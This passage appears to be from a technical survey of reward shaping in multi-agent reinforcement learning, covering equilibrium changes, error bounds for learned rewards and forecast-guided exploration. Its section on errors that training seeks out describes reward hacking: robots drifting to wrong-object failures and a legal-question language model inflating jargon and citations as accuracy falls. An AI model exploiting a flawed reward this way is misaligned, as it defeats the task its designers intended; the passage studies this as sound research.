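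Grześ used the same coordination game to show that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium. Suppose the episode stops as soon as the agents match, mismatch or collect the safe reward, and the mismatch state has a potential of 25 while the other final states have 0. Mismatching is then worth −10 + 25 = 15, more than either alternative, and neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Devlin and Kudenko's episodes had a third move, on which the shaping reward subtracted the potential of the state the agents had reached.

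#### A value forecast is also a forecast of the equilibrium

Lu and colleagues suggest using an agent's equilibrium value function as its potential. The agent can then compare its actions by looking only one step ahead, as long as the others play their equilibrium policies. But when a game has several equilibria, each can have its own value function. In the coordination game, the meeting point is worth 10 if the agents will match there. It is worth 0 if both would choose at random, and the first agent then does best to take the safe route. Each forecast is correct for one equilibrium, but shaping with 10 encourages learners to go to the meeting point, while shaping with 0 encourages them to take the safe route.

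A designer can use this to steer the agents. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) observes that a fixed potential may lead learners to a less desirable equilibrium, and treats the choice of shaping reward as a separate optimisation problem. An incentive designer adjusts the parameters of the added reward to bring the agents to the equilibrium with the highest welfare, without changing the original set of equilibria.

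Some later work overstates the guarantee. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the invariance proof for a vision-based potential and concludes that the equilibrium remains "stable and unchanged". The proof shows that the equilibrium is unchanged, but not that it is stable, because it only compares the returns of fixed policies. It can't establish whether agents that are still learning will reach an equilibrium or stay near one.

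### Shaping a stag hunt

The stag hunt is a standard game about whether to rely on a partner. Two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average, and hunting hare is worth 3, so hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare if p is at least 3/4.

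A potential that depends only on the state leaves this threshold at 3/4. Both hunters start in the same state and the episode ends after their choice, so the shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever they do. If the hunters must first walk to the stag's clearing, a high potential there means they receive a reward on arrival and lose it when they leave. The potential can still affect what they learn. If it leads both hunters to expect a high return from the clearing at the start, they will go there together, get 4 each, and have no reason to stop. If it favours the hare's field instead, they may keep hunting hare and get 3 each.

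A direct bonus changes the threshold. Suppose a forecaster predicts what the partner will do, and the agent gets an extra 1 for hunting stag whenever the forecast is "stag". With that forecast, hunting stag is worth 4p + 1, so it beats hare once p exceeds 1/2. An agent that follows the forecast gets a task reward of 4 instead of 3 if the forecast is right, and 0 instead of 3 if it is wrong.

Following a correct forecast therefore gains the agent 1, and following a wrong one loses it 3. Following the forecast still raises the average task reward only if the forecast is right more than three times in four. If "stag" forecasts are right 60% of the time, the bonus makes stag look better, at 3.4 against 3, but choosing it lowers the agent's average task reward from 3 to 2.4.

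The bonus can also help make the forecast it is based on come true. Suppose each hunter thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hunt stag. Without a bonus, both choose hare and each get 3. If both receive the bonus, both choose stag and each get 4. But if only one receives it, that hunter goes after the stag alone and gets 0.

The size of the bonus also matters. With a bonus of 1, an agent that learns its partner always hunts hare will go back to hare, because hunting stag alone earns it only 1. A bonus above 3 makes stag *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. An agent that receives a bonus of 3.5 for each hopeful forecast will keep hunting stag alone, even though its task reward is 0, for as long as the forecaster keeps making the same mistake.

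The table compares these rewards with three others. In the rows that mention a forecast, the forecast is "stag".

| Added reward | Stag pays if p is at least | Is "both hunt hare" an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a state-only potential | 3/4 | Yes |
| 1 for hunting stag, based on the forecast | 1/2 | Yes |
| 3.5 for hunting stag, based on the forecast | 0 | No |
| 1 for hunting stag, if the partner really does too | 3/5 | Yes |
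| 1 if the partner hunts stag, whatever the agent does | 3/4 | Yes |
| The partner's task reward | 3/8 | Yes |

The fourth row uses an *oracle signal*, a shaping reward computed from the true quantity instead of a forecast. However large this bonus is, an agent never receives it for hunting stag alone, so both agents hunting hare remains an equilibrium. Only a forecast-based bonus can remove that equilibrium.

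#### Learners that keep making mistakes

The threshold also matters for agents that never stop exploring. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0, which puts the threshold at 2/3. One hunter at a time reconsiders its choice, and is more likely to pick the action with the higher reward given its partner's current action. With moderate noise in these choices, the pair spends 85.3% of its time both hunting hare and 11.5% both hunting stag. With very little noise, the share for hare rises to 99.995%. The hunters end up with 3 each instead of 4 because hare is the safer choice when a partner sometimes makes mistakes.

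In this model the starting point has no lasting effect, so a potential that works like an initial belief wouldn't help in the long run, but a direct bonus would. In the version where a lone stag hunter gets 0, giving both hunters a bonus of more than 1 for every stag hunt brings the threshold below 1/2, and the pair then spends most of its time hunting stag as the noise becomes small. For Devlin and Kudenko's Q-learners, however, the potentials they started with still determined where they were when training ended. How long a potential's influence lasts therefore depends on how the agents learn and explore.

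### When the added reward makes a different game

The invariance proof works because the total shaping reward is the same whatever agent i does. A reward that depends on the other agents' actions or rewards usually lacks this property, because agent i's choices affect how much of it agent i receives. With such a reward, the agents are looking for the equilibria of a different game.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better for the individual, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Suppose the other player's reward is then added to each player's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating now gives 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. The only equilibrium is now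 for both to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán accepts that a designer may want this result, but argues that it should be reported as a change to the problem and not as a faster way to solve it.

A shaping reward that depends on another agent's action doesn't always change the game. In the fifth row of the table, the agent gets an extra 1 whenever its partner hunts stag, whatever it does itself. This adds the same amount to both of its options, so the threshold stays at 3/4. Difference rewards rely on the same principle, because the amount they subtract from the team's result depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's. Garrido-Merchán shows that, for this reason, they leave the equilibria in non-random policies unchanged in a one-shot team game.

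This exception often fails when the game continues, because an agent's action now can influence what the others do later. Suppose the stag hunt repeats forever, the partner always copies the agent's previous move, and the partner is about to hunt hare. The agent gets 3 in every round if it hunts hare forever. If it switches permanently to stag, it gets 0 once and then 4 in every later round, which is better only if γ is above 3/4. A bonus of 1 whenever the partner hunts stag raises the reward in those later rounds to 5, so switching is better if γ is above 3/5. At γ = 0.7 the bonus changes the agent's best response from hare to stag, although it does not change the best response in the one-shot game.

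Rewards that divide up a team's result need the same check. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) train a model to split the reward a team earns at the end of an episode into a share for each agent at each step. Each agent receives its shares on top of the team reward. The paper presents the method as a form of potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policies. But potential-based shaping rewards add up to the same total on every path from a given start, while the agents' shares add up to the team's final reward, which depends on what the agents did.

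An agent that can influence its share may therefore prefer a worse result for the team. If the team earns 10 and the agent's share is 50%, the agent receives 10 + 5 = 15. If the team earns 9 and the agent's share is 80%, it receives 9 + 7.2 = 16.2. Preserving the original equilibria would require a further condition, for example that an agent can't increase its share by changing its own behaviour.

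## How forecast error turns into lost return

A forecast's errors cancel along every path when the forecast is used as a potential, but errors in a direct bonus, or in a learned reward that replaces the task reward, do not. An agent can therefore end up with a worse policy even if it optimises such a reward perfectly. The size of the error and the discount factor limit how much worse the policy can be for a single agent, but not for a group.

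### A limit on what one learner can lose

Suppose an agent trains on a reward R̂ that never differs from the intended reward R by more than ε, whatever the state and action. At each step, a given policy's two rewards differ by at most ε, so its two returns differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best policy under R̂. The error can lower the apparent return of π* by at most ε/(1 − γ) and raise the apparent return of π̂ by at most the same amount. Since the apparent return of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*, its true return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of π*.

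With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so an error of a tenth of the reward range can reduce the return by up to a fifth of that maximum. An agent can come close to losing the full 20. Suppose it chooses once between two jobs that it will then do forever, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.41 per step. If R̂ is 0.1 too low for the first and 0.1 too high for the second, the predicted rewards are 0.5 and 0.51. The agent takes the second job and loses 0.19 at every step, which reduces its discounted return by 19.

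The bound is much less useful when rewards are sparse, which is when designers most often turn to shaping. If the only task reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the return can't exceed 1, so a bound of 20 on the loss is uninformative. Errors can also cause the agent to fail the task, because a mistaken reward of 0.1 for every step spent away from the goal lets it collect 10 by never going there. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the error must be no more than 0.0005 per step.

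For a direct bonus, the result depends on which reward we treat as intended. If it is the task reward plus the oracle signal, ε is the forecast's error multiplied by the bonus weight. A forecast that is off by up to 0.2, with a weight of 0.5, gives ε = 0.1. But the bound then limits the loss in a return that includes the oracle bonus, and maximising that return may already reduce task return.

If we take the task reward alone as the intended reward, the whole bonus counts as error, whether the forecast is right or wrong. Suppose the bonus lies between 0 and b. In an endless task, subtracting b/2 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and the resulting reward differs from the task reward by at most b/2. The agent therefore loses at most b/(1 − γ) in task return, however bad the forecast. When γ = 0.99, a bonus capped at 0.05 can reduce task return by at most 5 out of 100. Capping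 the bonus also limits how much a good forecast can guide the agent.

### Why the same bound doesn't protect a group

The argument carries over to Markov games in one respect. Suppose every agent's reward is within ε of the intended one, and the agents reach a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and averaging over the others' actions keeps the reward error within ε. Each agent could therefore gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return by changing its policy, so the agents have reached an approximate equilibrium of the intended game.

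Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, proved a more general version that also allows errors in the transition probabilities. Their result limits how much one agent could gain by deviating, which is different from how much the group has lost. They point out that it does not guarantee that the new equilibrium is near any equilibrium of the original game.

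A game with two actions shows how far apart these can be.

| Outcome | True payoffs | Payoffs with an error of +0.2 on defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 each | 5 each |
| One defects | 4.9 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 5.1 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1.2 each |

In the true game, an agent whose partner cooperates does best to cooperate too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The forecast error makes defecting better whatever the partner does, so mutual defection becomes the only equilibrium and each agent's true payoff falls from 5 to 1.

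For a single round, the bound on the gain from deviating is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Mutual defection satisfies it, because an agent that switched to cooperating alone would fall from 1 to 0. Yet each agent gets 4 less than under mutual cooperation. If the agents play forever with γ = 0.99, each gets a return of 500 from always cooperating and 100 from always defecting, while the bound is 40.

The error does so much damage because cooperation beats defection by only 0.1 when the partner cooperates. The size of the loss does not depend on that margin. If we replace 5 with 1,000 and 4.9 with 999.9, each agent loses 999 from the same error, so no formula using only ε and γ can bound the group's loss.

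An error in one agent's reward is enough to end mutual cooperation. If the first agent overvalues defecting by more than 0.1, it defects, and the second agent's best response under its own correct reward is to defect too. Smaller errors leave mutual cooperation as an equilibrium but make it harder to reach. Without any error, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates with a probability of at least 91%. An error of +0.05 on defecting raises that threshold to about 95%. In this game, an error in the other direction must exceed 1 to remove mutual defection as an equilibrium.

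A central learner that chose both actions to maximise the total payoff would still choose mutual cooperation, because even with the error its total is 10, compared with 5.1 if one agent defects and 2.4 if both do. The bound for one learner applies to this central learner, but not to agents that each respond to the others separately.

Two-player zero-sum games, such as Littman's soccer game, are also safer. Subramanian and colleagues note that all equilibria of such a game have the same value. If the mistaken rewards still sum to zero, a player following an equilibrium policy of the mistaken game is guaranteed at least the true game's value minus 2ε/(1 − γ) against any opponent.

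### Noise, bias and shared mistakes

The bound is the same for all errors of a given size, but some do much less harm than others. Suppose the error on defecting is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, drawn again each time. The expected payoffs are then correct, and mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, also define rewards as a fixed function plus zero-mean noise. A policy's value in their model depends only on the expected reward.

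Fresh noise still slows learning. When its partner cooperates, an agent has to detect a difference of 0.1 between its two actions. After the agent defects 16 times, the average noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the agent will usually rank the actions correctly. If the difference were 0.01, the same reliability would take 1,600 tries. An agent that stops exploring before then may settle on the wrong action.

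A trained forecaster usually gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats its mistake whenever a situation recurs. Suppose an agent has ten actions worth 0.5 and one worth 0.6. The forecaster values the best action correctly, overvalues five of the others by 0.15 and undervalues the remaining five by 0.15. Its errors average zero across the actions, but the agent will choose an action that appears to be worth 0.65 and lose 0.1 at every step, and training the agent longer will only reinforce that choice.

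Nika and colleagues' main result shows the difference between noise and bias in a game. Their agents learn rewards from m comparisons between pairs of recorded trajectories, where a label shows which of the two each agent prefers. An attacker may alter a share c of the comparisons. The Nash gap, which is the total that agents could gain by each deviating alone, is at most of the order of

n·c^(1−o(1)) + n/√m

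for n agents, leaving out factors such as the length of the game. The exponent 1 − o(1) is close to 1 when c is small. With a hundred times as much data, the sampling term shrinks to a tenth, but the corruption term stays the same. This result requires data that cover the whole game well. With narrower coverage, the corruption term grows to the order of n√c, so corrupting 1% of the data contributes a factor of 0.1 instead of about 0.01.

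When several agents use the same forecaster, they make the same mistakes. Whether this hurts depends on the task. Suppose two robots each go where a forecast places an object, and each forecast is right 70% of the time. If one robot can retrieve the object alone, they succeed 91% of the time with separate forecasters whose errors are independent, and 70% of the time with a shared one. If both robots have to lift it together, they succeed 49% of the time with separate forecasters and still 70% of the time with a shared one. Averaging the outputs of many forecasters reduces their independent errors but leaves any error they share.

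### Why a low average error can hide a large loss

The bound requires the error to be small everywhere, but developers can usually measure only its average on test data, which is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions at every step. The best action has a true reward of 0.9, and the learned reward is correct for every action except one, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. If the test data contain each action equally often, the average error is only 0.001. But an agent that maximizes the learned reward will choose the bad action every time, and with γ = 0.99 it will lose 90 in discounted return compared with always choosing the best action.

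The trained agent takes the bad action 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the test data, so using the average test error as ε would give a bound on the loss of 0.2, which is too low. If each state-action pair occurs at most K times as often under a policy as in the test data, the policy's average error per step is at most K times the average test error. Applying this to both the best policy and the learned one bounds the loss by 2K/(1 − γ) times the average test error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) derives a bound of this form. Here K is 1,000 and the bound is 200, which is more than any policy can lose. If the bad action were rarer in the test data, the average test error would be even lower, but the loss would still be 90.

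Another approach is to compare how two rewards rank policies. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and a large one means that a large loss is possible. Potential-based shaping does not change the order of policies, so it does not affect these distances, even when it makes the average reward error large.

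#### Errors that training seeks out

In the example with 1,000 actions, the learned reward never changes, but the agent encounters more error as training makes it take the bad action more often. Partial training can hide this problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on scores from a learned visual reward model. The model's overall accuracy conceals how poorly it handles failures in which the robot manipulates the wrong object. Mild optimisation increases both successes and wrong-object failures, so a developer who checks only for a higher success rate would not notice the problem. In one case, wrong-object attempts had the highest scores, and strong optimisation shifted the robot from successes to those failures.

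A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose a robot initially succeeds 50% of the time, handles the wrong object 10% of the time and fails in other ways 40% of the time. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. A common form of training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The penalty is weighted by β, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The solution multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

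| Penalty β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 35% | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.90 |

The average score rises throughout, but the success rate rises and then collapses.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions, and the model's accuracy fell almost from the start. Between training steps 15 and 45, the average learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had barely moved from its starting point by a standard measure of the distance between policies. After all 476 steps, its answers to a set of 320 questions were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. Of those answers, 141 had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

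Not every large error leads to such a result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse training in which the policy gives each output a probability and gradually shifts it towards outputs with above-average rewards. An output whose mistaken reward is still below average generally doesn't gain probability. An output that is very unlikely at the start also has little influence, because its influence is proportional to its current probability. For example, an output with a probability of one in a million and a reward 1 above average initially has 10,000 times less influence than one with a probability of 10% and a reward 0.1 above average. The guarantee for unlikely outputs weakens exponentially as training continues, so it offers limited protection in a long run.

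Their analysis also shows why *ranking accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which a reward model scores the better output higher, can be a poor predictor of the trained model's performance. It gives equal weight to mistakes about outputs the agent will never produce and mistakes about outputs that training will make common. Shang and colleagues devised versions that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted performance better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

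#### Where a forecast must be accurate in a game

A data set in which both agents in a game always cooperate can show that each gets a return of 5, but not whether a lone defector would get 4.9 or 5.1, which determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that data covering a single joint policy are not enough to learn an equilibrium. The data are sufficient if they cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent.

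*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) depicts this requirement for two players as a cross in the payoff table, centred on the equilibrium. In a game with ten actions each, the cross contains 19 of the 100 cells. The paper also shows that the data may not need to cover the whole cross, because it can be enough to cover, for each agent, the deviation with the highest optimistic estimate. These results apply to algorithms that allow for uncertainty where data are scarce, a safeguard that agents lack if they simply maximise a learned reward.

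### Forecasts that inform planning

Several recent bounds and noise tests concern forecasts of what will happen next, which the agent uses for planning rather than reward shaping. The agent still tries to maximise the task reward, and a wrong forecast lowers return because the agent misjudges where its actions lead.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions*, study an agent that receives a forecast for the next K steps and commits to K actions before receiving another. The forecast predicts actual outcomes, not just their probabilities. For example, an agent that earns 1 for calling a fair coin correctly averages 0.5 without a forecast and 1 with a perfect one. The researchers compare their forecast-using agent with an ideal planner that knows the entire future, and bound the difference in return by the sum of three losses, which come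 from the limited forecast window, forecast error, and actions whose outcomes the forecast doesn't cover.

If the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is ε at every step, the forecast-error term in the bound is γε/(1 − γ)². This has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) compared with the bound for reward errors, because a wrong next state can affect the estimated value of every later step, not just the current one. With γ = 0.95, the term is 380ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 20, so the bound becomes uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.05.

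They also tested their method, BOLA, on a simulated wind farm that uses a battery to avoid penalties for delivering less power than promised. The savings fell roughly in proportion to the forecast error. Longer forecasts saved more when they were accurate but lost their advantage faster as the error grew. With a relative error of 30%, every version still beat a controller without forecasts.

That comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, explain that the controller without forecasts plans as if the current price and power shortfall would never change. They added a stronger reference policy, which also lacks forecasts but uses a model of how prices and shortfalls usually develop. They then varied the noise from 0 to 100% and reported that their planner performed substantially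 better than existing methods, including BOLA.

Pla and colleagues' planner revises its plan after every step and gives less weight to unreliable forecasts. Suppose strong wind occurs 30% of the time, and a forecast is right 80% of the time whether the wind is strong or weak. After a forecast of strong wind, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The planner uses this probability instead of treating strong wind as certain. Pla and colleagues prove that such a planner can come as close as desired to the best policy that receives the same noisy forecasts. Exact planning is NP-hard with forecasts of two or more steps, so no efficient general method is likely to exist, but near-optimal planning takes polynomial time for any fixed forecast length.

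This guarantee measures loss against a policy that has the same noise, so the noise itself doesn't count as a loss. The proof assumes errors are independent across time and across state-action pairs. The wind-farm test also draws fresh noise for each date, and the planner knows how large the noise is. Neither result covers a forecaster that keeps making the same mistake, and Pla and colleagues leave biased and correlated errors to future work.

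Errors can also compound when a planner feeds one prediction into the next. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, analyse this for networks, such as agents and the tools they use. Their bound on lost return includes a term for reward error with the same form as the bound for one learner, 2ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), where H is the number of steps planned. Another term covers errors in the predicted state, which each step can multiply by ρ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1.1, extending the plan from 10 to 30 steps multiplies the growth factor in that term by about 19.

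Wang, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving*, apply similar reasoning to simulated traffic with 150 or 230 vehicles. Each vehicle predicts what will happen around it, and nearby vehicles can share compressed descriptions of what they observe and where they plan to go. Sharing raised prediction accuracy from 75% to 87% five steps ahead, and from 58% to 72% sixty steps ahead. It also roughly doubled the return compared with using local observations alone. However, sharing also gives each vehicle more information to act on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecast error.

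Wang and colleagues' theory connects forecast error to lost return more directly. If the prediction error never exceeds e, a vehicle's return is at most about L(1 + M)e/(1 − γ) lower than it would be with all the information in the system. L and M measure how sharply rewards and policies, respectively, can change when the state changes slightly. With both equal to 1, the bound is 2e/(1 − γ), the same form as the bound for reward errors. Wang and colleagues left out equilibria because they considered them too hard to compute in real time. Their bound therefore covers only one vehicle's own return and, like the one for a single learner, can't rule out a group in which every vehicle responds sensibly to the others and all of them do badly.

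## When a rough forecast speeds learning

Potential-based shaping keeps the same best policy with any potential, even one that is zero everywhere and adds no reward, so the invariance theorem doesn't help in choosing a potential that speeds learning. Learning speed depends on how well the forecast ranks states and on whether the learning algorithm can use that ranking.

### What a perfect potential would do

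Suppose the potential equals the optimal value function V*, the best achievable expected return from each state. The expected shaped reward for action a in state s is then

r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This shaped reward is zero for a best action. For any other action, it is negative by the amount of return the agent loses by choosing it. In the X/Y problem, V* is 10 at X, 8 at Y and 9 at the start. Going to X earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going to Y earns 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8. An agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead, without learning what happens later.

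If Φ is within ε of V* everywhere, errors in the potential can change the difference between two actions' shaped rewards by up to 2γε. X still ranks above Y as long as their potentials are each off by less than 1. An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate shaped reward would get a return at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below optimal. Adding the same amount to every potential changes none of these comparisons, so a forecast can be far too high overall and still rank actions correctly.

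Canonaco and colleagues show that value iteration needs less computation when it starts closer to V*. Value iteration finds V* for a known task by repeatedly updating every state's value from its successors' values. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing an initial error of 100 to 0.1 takes up to 688 sweeps. Starting from a potential within 10 of V* takes at most 459. This result doesn't cover the experience an agent must also gather when it doesn't know the task.

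For that case they tried rough potentials on three Atari games. They solved a simplified version of each game and used its values as the potential for the real one. They removed the cars from Freeway, a game about crossing a road, and the monsters from the main hall of Venture, a treasure hunt. Agents with these potentials learned faster than the same agents without them. The gain was largest in Venture, where an agent needs a long sequence of correct moves before it earns any reward. Inside Venture's treasure rooms, however, the safe route depends heavily on the monsters, so a potential that ignored them would have misled the agent.

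### Why an accurate potential can still fail

A Q-learner's update also includes its own estimate of future return, which at first is the initial Q-value, Q₀. The first update moves an entry from Q₀ towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the shaped reward, so the entry rises only if R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used this condition to explain how even V* can fail as a potential. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, any shaped reward below 0.05 lowers a Q-table entry. The best actions earn 0, so their entries fall too, and the agent keeps trying the other actions. With Q₀ = −1, many wrong actions raise their entries, and the agent tends to repeat whichever it tried first.

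On a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential, agents that started from 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Agents that started from 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle. Starting slightly below 0 avoided this delay.

Initial values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential adds (γ − 1)c to the reward for each move between non-terminal states. If the task usually pays r per step, setting c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, where Q₀ is the initial value, cancels the mismatch. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the potential ranked every square correctly in all cases, but the agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift.

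The shift can cause problems when an episode ends. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, it lowers the potentials by about 20. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so ending an episode anywhere earns a large positive shaping reward. Some agents learned such a task very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. In Mountain Car, where a neural network learns to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, the network solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts tested, and it did best with the one that cancelled the step reward.

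### A shorter horizon in exchange for bias

A learner can use a good forecast more directly if it also plans less far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, HuRL, that lowers the discount factor and adds part of the forecast h of the next state's value to the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)], with discount factor λγ.

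At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent evaluates an action only by its immediate reward and the forecast for the next state. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and λ = 0.95 cuts this to about 17. A shorter horizon makes the agent's estimates less variable, so it needs less experience. It also introduces bias, because errors in h can change which policy looks best.

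Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss into a part due to solving the shortened task imperfectly and a part due to bias. If the forecast h is within ε of the optimal value V*, up to an added constant, their formula implies a bias of at most 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ), which is tighter than the bound they state. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε at λ = 0, 9.9ε at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the forecast most when it has little experience.

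The HuRL paper's example of a row of ten squares shows that a forecast from a worse policy can be more useful. The best policy always moves right, but a short-sighted policy moves left for a small reward. A policy that moves at random earns even less from the starting square than the short-sighted one. Yet with λ = 0.5, HuRL found the best policy when h was set to the random policy's values, but not when it was set to the short-sighted policy's values. The random policy's values rise and fall across the row in the same way as V*.

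In five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each, HuRL generally learned faster than the standard algorithm, though the gain was small in one task and the final result may have been worse in another. Using the same forecasts as potentials, without shortening the horizon, did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was partly because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, and the algorithm is sensitive to that scale. They tuned its learning rate and discount factor without shaping, then tuned the schedule for λ separately, which gave HuRL an advantage. A test on one robot provides better evidence that shortening the horizon helps, because keeping the forecast but raising λ above 0.98 made performance worse.

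### Using a forecast to decide where to explore

Exploration can take many trials even when the horizon is short. In a maze with two long corridors, a rough forecast may let an agent ignore the wrong corridor rather than search both. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analysed this benefit by modifying an exploration algorithm called UCBVI.

UCBVI is given the reward function but has to learn the transitions. It counts the number of times N it has tried each action in each state, estimates where the action leads, and adds an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/√N. It then plans as if the bonuses were real rewards and follows the resulting policy for one episode. The bonus is proportional to the episode length H because, with rewards of up to 1 per step, an unexplored state could be worth as much as H.

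The modified algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a forecast Ṽ of each state's value. Its main assumption is that, for some known β ≥ 1,

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state.

If β = 1.5 and the forecast for a state is 0.6, the true value can't exceed 0.9. The algorithm uses this in two ways:

- **Scaled bonus.** The exploration bonus depends on βṼ for the likely next states instead of on H. In a 100-step maze with a single reward of 1, this replaces a scale of 100 with one close to 1, so exploration ends much sooner.
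- **Projection.** During planning, the algorithm caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

Suppose a junction is worth 0.8 because the right corridor leads to the goal, and the forecast for the left corridor is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the left corridor's value is capped at 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Once the agent has tried the left turn often enough to know where it leads, it stops going there and never has to explore the states reachable only that way. The number of tries needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin between the junction's value and the cap, here 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35.

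Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit in *regret*, the total return lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithms, the main term in their bound after T episodes is

HβṼ_max √(S_remain · A · T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest forecast, A is the number of actions and S_remain is the number of states that the forecast can't rule out. The ruled-out states contribute only terms that grow logarithmically with T. If the forecast rules out three quarters of the states, the main term halves. A looser forecast costs twice over, since a larger β raises the bound directly and also leaves more states to explore. The proof starts from a weaker bound than the best one known for UCBVI, so it shows a clear advantage only when the forecast rules out a large part of the task.

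Their maze tests are consistent with this. The modified algorithm beat UCBVI by a wide margin in a double corridor, where half the maze was irrelevant, and by much less in a single corridor. The projection usually contributed more than the scaled bonus. Adding random noise to the forecast slowed learning, but even the noisiest version did better than no shaping. These forecasts were all distorted copies of V*, and each result averages only three runs, so the tests are weak evidence about forecasts that a designer has to build without knowing V*.

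#### Decay, and what it doesn't repair

Another test compared UCBVI-Shaped with the common practice of adding Ṽ to the reward at every step. With a misleading forecast, the agent with the undecayed bonus got stuck away from the goal, while UCBVI-Shaped reached it. An undecayed bonus, collected repeatedly, can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. A bonus that decays as 1/√N falls to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits and to a hundredth after 10,000, so the task reward eventually determines what the agent does. The test added the undecayed bonus directly to the reward, so it doesn't show that potential-based shaping needs decay.

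The projection, unlike the bonus, never fades. If the forecast for the correct corridor is 0.3 when its true value is 0.8, the cap of 0.45 stays in place however much the agent learns, and it will prefer any other route worth 0.5. The algorithm is safe against forecasts that are too high, but not against ones that are too low by more than a factor of β. Gupta and colleagues suggest running several values of β and letting an outer algorithm favour those that earn the most. In their tests this worked about as well as knowing β, except when β was large. (Other methods learn a weight for the shaping reward itself.)

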